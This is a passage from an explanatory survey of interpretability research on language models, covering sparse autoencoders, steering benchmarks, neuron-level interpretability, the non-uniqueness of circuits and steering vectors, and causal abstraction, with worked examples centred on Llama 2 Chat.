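$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

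If these four values are 4, 0, 3.6 and 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. The ideal scores are 1 and 0. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because it means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

### What exists for Llama 2

There seems to be no public sparse autoencoder for Llama 2 Chat, and the circuit studies above used GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. *Llama Scope* (2024) compares the main sets of autoencoders for larger models:

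| Model | Number of features | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 or 128,000 | all |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 16,000 to 1 million | all |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | the middle one |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 to 16 million | one late layer |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also released autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

An autoencoder trained on a Llama 2 base model might work on the matching chat model. According to the forum post *saes usually transfer between base and chat models*, such transfer worked for Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model, but not for the first Gemma 2B. For *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Llama 2 7B, apparently the base model, because no public ones were available.

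They studied questions where a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model remembers. They recorded activations from cases where the model followed the passage and cases where it followed its memory, and selected the features that best predicted which it would do. To steer towards memory, they removed the features linked to following the passage and added those linked to memory. These are the shares of questions that Llama 2 7B answered as intended on one of their two datasets:

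| Method | Steered towards memory | Steered towards the passage |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| Steering vector | 31.4% | 47.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | 31.2% | 54.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 31.7% | 63.3% |
| Autoencoder features | 43.8% | 69.3% |

This is a strong result for autoencoders on a Llama 2 model, but the method also adjusts the edit to each input. It removes a feature only to the extent that the feature is present, and adds one only up to its usual level. When the researchers made the same edit for every input, the results were close to those with no intervention. An ordinary steering vector isn't adjusted this way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the learned features.

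### Benchmarks that compare methods

RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity in Llama 2 7B without changing the others. For example, a method might try to make the model place Paris in a different country while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so a method that replaces everything about Paris scores badly. The best method learned its directions from activation swaps, and its training also penalised changes to the other attributes. Unlike an autoencoder, it was trained on labelled data for the distinction that the benchmark tests.

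The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers newer models. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method there. Another part tests whether a method can find where a model holds an intermediate result. Directions trained with supervision did best, while autoencoder features did no better than the raw activation values.

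AxBench, also from 2025, tests steering in Gemma 2. The model receives an ordinary instruction while the steering method tries to make it mention a concept such as baseball. A language model then rates the reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. The original paper concluded that even simple baselines steered better than autoencoders, and that prompting was much better than the interventions.

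Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this was unfair to autoencoders, because the features had poor labels and all used the same steering strength. They relabelled features of the Gemma 2 9B autoencoders using 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a strength for each feature separately. To steer, they set feature $k$ to a fixed value $\alpha$ and kept the reconstruction error, which amounts to

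$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_k)\, f_k$$

This is ordinary steering along $f_k$, except that the push is smaller when the feature is already active.

With several forums, the scores came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is imperfect because its score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The rating for including the concept is more convincing, because autoencoder features nearly matched prompting on the same labels. Bad labels therefore explain part of the original failure. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, as a causal check on whether a feature's label is right.

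Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders, the logit lens, the tuned lens and probes with steering vectors and prompting, on models including Llama 2 7B. They chose ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts. For each method, they increased the topic's feature and checked whether the topic appeared in the output and the text stayed coherent. To steer with the logit lens, they raised the relevant token's score and converted the new scores back into an activation with an approximate inverse of the output matrix.

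The lens methods had the highest success rates among the four interpretability methods, partly because each topic was a specific word or phrase and the features of the logit lens are the tokens of the vocabulary. A concept like sycophancy has no corresponding token. Success varied across features and models, and the interventions often made the text less coherent, so simple prompting did better overall.

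Prompting is a fair baseline when the goal is to control the output. It is less relevant to explanation, because a prompt that gets the model to write about baseball shows nothing about how the model represents baseball.

### A good reconstruction can miss what matters

An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, and its loss doesn't depend on how the rest of the model uses them. If an activation is (10, 0.1) and later layers use only the second number, the reconstruction (10, 0) captures 99.99% of the activation's squared length but loses everything the model uses. This can happen in practice. When Zhao and colleagues replaced activations with edited reconstructions, accuracy fell to nearly zero, so they instead kept the original activation and added only the change in the features to it.

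A feature that responds selectively to a concept may have little effect on the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to work out whether Mary or John received something. The autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but the fifteen features that responded strongly to particular names together explained only 31%. Removing one of these features lowered the logit of its name by about 0.7, but the model still chose the right name 98% of the time with all fifteen removed. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still responded to the right names but had much less effect on the answer.

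The 98% may understate the features' importance. The right name normally led the wrong one by 3.7 logits, so the lead could shrink a lot without changing the answer. The experiment still shows that the model doesn't need these features to answer correctly, although a researcher looking only at their selectivity would probably have called them the model's representation of the names.

Anthropic also notes the practical problem that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues address such weaknesses in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) by training an 8-billion-parameter model whose output passes through labelled concepts from the start. This approach can't help with models that are already trained, such as Llama 2 Chat. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability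 team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to using interpretability in current safety work.

### The return to single neurons

One clear advantage of neurons over learned features is that they are parts of the model itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't require training a second network.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had treated the numbers in a feed-forward step's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units before the second matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages computations to align with those units, whereas the output has no such preferred axes. Better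 attribution closed the remaining gap between neurons and features, and about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The test used subject-verb agreement in sentences built from templates, so it is weak evidence about behaviours as varied as refusal.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3 32B have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable by its most generous measure.

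Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, because many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts respond to one concept that was extended step by step. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. This is good evidence that superposition was not the main problem in that image model. The 90% for language models is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata says it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

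A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more measurable evidence from Qwen3.6 35B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is much easier to rule out than text on a related topic. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron. This is a better test of an explanation because the description must be accurate enough to replace part of the neuron's function. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

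The sparsity result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. A neuron-level explanation of a large model's output may therefore involve many neurons, even if each one is easy to understand.

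In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how a change in a middle layer typically affects the model's later output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

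This test only detects neurons that promote unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that promoted one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes would pass, and a researcher would still need the context to know what it was doing. The result therefore doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, though both count against the idea that neurons are too tangled to interpret. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

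*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested how useful neurons are in practice. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and output vectors detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

Researchers could try all this on Llama 2 Chat without first training a dictionary for it. It is uncertain whether its neurons would be as readable, because Cammarata's retrained image model suggests that readability can depend on architecture, and the language models in these studies are all newer than Llama 2 Chat.

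## What output tests can and cannot prove about a representation

In much of the causal evidence so far, researchers change neurons, a direction or a whole activation, and the output changes as they expected. But a quite different internal change might have had the same effect, and then we can't tell from the output which change matches what the model represents. Several recent papers argue that this problem is widespread, though some of their arguments prove less than claimed.

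### Could many vectors steer equally well?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given steering vector. A small change $v$ to an activation changes the logits by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ holds the slope of every logit with respect to every number in the activation. If some vector $u$ satisfies $Ju = 0$, then

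$$J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + u$ have the same effect to first order, as does $v$ plus any multiple of $u$. Take a model with three numbers in its activation and two tokens in its vocabulary:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (1, 2, 0), \qquad u = (0, 0, 5)$$

Both $v$ and $v + u$ change the logits by (1, 2), although their cosine similarity is only 0.41. A researcher who tested only outputs couldn't choose between them.

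The algebra is correct, but a real model may have no such $u$. The example has more activation numbers than tokens, whereas Llama 2 7B has 4,096 activation numbers and 32,000 tokens. For Llama, $Ju = 0$ is 32,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, and $u = 0$ may be the only solution. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that a model's outputs vary in far fewer ways than its vocabulary allows, and they ignore directions whose effect falls below a small threshold. But those directions still have a small effect. If a third token had the slopes (0, 0, 0.01), $u$ would change its logit by only 0.05, but a vector 100 times as long would change it by 5, so the supply of equivalent vectors would no longer be infinite.

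$J$ also differs between prompts, and a steering vector has to work on many of them. Suppose that on another prompt the model ignores the second number instead of the third:

$$J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now $u$ raises the second token's logit by 5, and only the zero vector is harmless on both prompts. In their proof, Venkatesh and Kurapath choose $u$ for one $J$ but state the result for every prompt. They argue in an appendix that more prompts wouldn't help, because all prompts leave the same directions unused. But they assume this, and their illustration gives every prompt the same unused dimensions. After its last layer, Llama 2 does have a practically harmless direction, the direction of the final vector $x$. The model rescales $x$, so making it longer changes almost nothing. But $x$ points in a different direction on every prompt.

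The argument also holds only for small changes. If a logit equals $h_1 + h_2^2$ and $h_2$ is 0, the slope for $h_2$ is zero, but adding 3 to $h_2$ raises the logit by 9. Steering vectors have to be large enough to change behaviour, so the approximation may fail at the sizes researchers use. $J$ also describes only the next token, while contrastive activation addition affects the whole reply.

In another argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath transform all the activations with an invertible matrix $A$ and compensate in the next layer's weights. Adding $Av$ in the new network then has the same effect as adding $v$ in the original. But they concede that they can't construct such a transformation for a frozen model without retraining. In the original network, adding $Av$ will usually have a different effect from adding $v$.

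Researchers can also examine activations, which they already use to compute $v$. If formal and casual messages differ along $v$ but not along $u$, the activations are evidence for $v$ over $v + u$, even when steering can't distinguish the two.

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour. In Llama 2 7B Chat, vectors made from seven kinds of prompt all steered the same behaviours on average, though some pairs of vectors were almost perpendicular.

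### Did the tested vectors steer at all?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They computed a vector $v$ for traits such as formality and politeness from contrast pairs, added a random perpendicular vector $u$, and compared the replies produced with $v$ and with $v + u$. In an early version of the paper, which scored replies partly by counting formal or polite words, the average scores differed by only 0.05 to 0.16 standard deviations.

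How surprising this is depends on the length of $u$. In the latest version $u$ has length 1, and the paper doesn't report the length of $v$. If $v$ has length 10, adding $u$ turns it by less than 6 degrees, and nearly identical replies are what anyone would expect. If $v$ also has length 1, it turns by 45 degrees. The early version describes choosing the size of $u$ so that $v + u$ is about as long as $v$. Since the two are perpendicular,

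$$\lVert v + u \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2$$

and this is possible only if $u$ is short.

A worse problem is that none of the tables compares $v$ with no steering. If neither $v$ nor $v + u$ affects formality, the replies will be equally formal, and the experiment will seem to confirm the theory. There is reason to suspect that this happened. The early version lists a result for the random perpendicular vector alone, apparently as a percentage of the score with $v$, and the values run from 95.6% to 101.5%. If so, the random vector did about as well as the steering vector.

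The logits point the same way. For this test, the early version used a perpendicular vector $u$ and a random vector $r$ that were both as long as $v$, and computed

$$R = \frac{\lVert z(v) - z(v+u) \rVert}{\lVert z(v) - z(r) \rVert}$$

where $z(\cdot)$ stands for the logits after steering with a vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath take values below 1 to mean that $u$ disturbs the model less than a random direction does. However, the top of the fraction adds $u$ to $v$, while the bottom replaces $v$ with $r$. To first order, the bottom measures the effect of $v - r$, which is about 1.41 times as long as $u$ because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give $R \approx 0.71$. The six reported values average 0.70. In the latest version, a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ changed Qwen's logits nearly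 as much as $v$ did, so it was hardly invisible to the model.

The paper also estimates that 57 of 4,096 directions affect the output in Llama and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. It bases these counts on how activations vary, not on $J$. A change along a direction in which activations normally don't vary can still greatly change the output, as with the idle number in the patching example, so the counts don't show how many directions can be changed without affecting the output.

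A better experiment would first show that steering with $v$ works better than no steering. It would then measure $J$ on many prompts, choose a vector $u$ of the same length as $v$ that has little effect on the output for any of them, and test $v + u$ on new prompts.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The evidence that circuits aren't unique is stronger. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the task where GPT-2 has to work out whether Mary or John received something. They trained a mask to keep as few as possible of the roughly 32,500 connections between the model's components, and set the rest to zero, without stopping the model from choosing the right name. Then they searched for a second circuit, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

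The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each gave the right name every time. They shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. A researcher who had run a single search could easily have called its result the only mechanism.

It's less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing, even though over 90% of the second circuit remained. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the model's other connections interfere with the second circuit. Training a mask over so many connections might also build a circuit that the full model never uses. Despite the penalty, the circuits shared about twice as many connections as the 46 or so expected from two random sets of these sizes.

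In another search, they found a circuit with just three connections. They could exclude any one of the three and still find other circuits that worked well, which is evidence against a small essential core. They conclude that each circuit is one of many that can produce the behaviour, not that circuit discovery is invalid.

In a very small network, researchers can count the alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it:

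$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b), \qquad (a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a)$$

Different circuits can produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could label each circuit's neurons as logic gates in 536 consistent ways.

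XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there are few observations that could rule out an explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A chat model performs far more tasks, which may reduce the number further. But enlarging the network by widening its hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000.

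The same question arises for groups of neurons in language models. Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from Qwen3 32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a result needs. Yavuz used smaller base models from three families and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those the model produced when given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), then repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

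The full group made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28, two non-overlapping subsets could each do so. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, but arithmetic makes the pattern plausible. If each neuron shifts the lead by 0.5 logits, any five neurons overturn a lead of 2, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. Overturning a lead of 4 takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine among the 12 must overlap. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore reflects how close the model was to changing its answer, and is weak evidence of how it stores the information.

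Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a standard control can mislead. In Qwen3 0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city.

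### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network, an approach called causal abstraction. For the Mary and John task, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable that records which of the two names comes up again. The method goes as follows:

1. Train a reversible map $\phi$ that turns activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable.
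2. Run the model on two prompts and swap those coordinates between them.
3. Convert the result back into an activation with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the model continue.
4. Check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the trained map and pointed out that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen alignment between the network's parts and the algorithm's.

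*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and have, for every output, some activation that produces it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

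The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm itself. Every prompt has its own activation, so $\phi$ can act as a lookup table that identifies the prompt, and $\phi^{-1}$ can return whichever activation makes the later layers give the required answer. The match is then due more to the map's computation than to the network's.

On the Mary and John task, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy with Pythia language models whose weights were random and which therefore couldn't solve the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. The non-linear map failed when tested on names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn one that works on new inputs, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard.

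Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to allow only linear maps when there is independent reason to think the feature is linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for, and notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained language model that needed a non-linear map. Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features* (2026), a flexible kind of linear map made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this may not settle where the network represents each variable.

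### Three levels of claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match each claim to one of three kinds of evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Consider the claim "Llama 2 Chat answered this customer formally because it represented the message as formal", with $v$ as the supposed formality direction. The results here are invented:

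| Level | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations lie further along $v$ before formal replies | The activation predicts the reply's tone |
| Intervention | Adding $v$ on 200 casual requests raises formal replies from 20% to 60% | This change makes formal replies more common on such requests |
| Counterfactual | This customer's message gets a casual reply once the part along $v$ has its usual casual value | This reply would have been casual after that change |

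An association between an activation and a reply doesn't establish that the activation affects the reply, because an earlier layer could affect both. Steering the activation measures an average effect, which can't show how any one reply would change, because steering often moves individual Llama 2 Chat answers in the opposite direction from the one intended.

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a language model. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can rerun the same message with the same weights and random numbers, changing only the representation's component along $v$. Labeling $v$ correctly is still the harder problem. It may track business as well as formality, in which case the rerun doesn't prove the original claim. The result also applies only to the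 message tested.

They also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as possibly making a counterfactual claim, but which many researchers use to mean only that a probe can find the information. They therefore describe the gaps between claims and evidence as potential.

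### Proposed remedies, and whether uniqueness matters

Some remedies take little effort. Yavuz recommends testing random neurons, replacing activations with values from other inputs, reporting how many neurons the effect needs, and stating the size of the model's original lead. Choosing the simplest explanation is of limited help, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation even in their tiny networks.

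Other remedies add assumptions. Venkatesh and Kurapath list four that could make a steering vector unique:

- the traits vary independently
- the vector has few nonzero numbers
- the data come from several settings in which misleading correlations change but the trait's effect doesn't
- the vectors at different layers are related in a known way

They didn't test whether any of these works, and the first is doubtful for their own traits, because formal writing is often polite.

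Joshi and colleagues put more weight on collecting the right data. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. For a concept such as sentiment, the equivalent of the magnet is a set of texts in which sentiment changes while the topic doesn't. One method they discuss, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in various concepts, and provably recovers those concepts if its assumptions hold. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate the two concepts.

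One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation that lets people predict and control a model is good enough, even if others would work equally well.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of tests is evidence about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. For example, with the small matrices above, $v$ and $v + u$ are equally good on the first prompt, but on the second $v + u$ adds 5 to a logit that $v$ does not change. Either vector works for steering replies to prompts like the first. To find out which of them is the model's "formality", a researcher should look for prompts like the second, where the two vectors predict different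 outputs.
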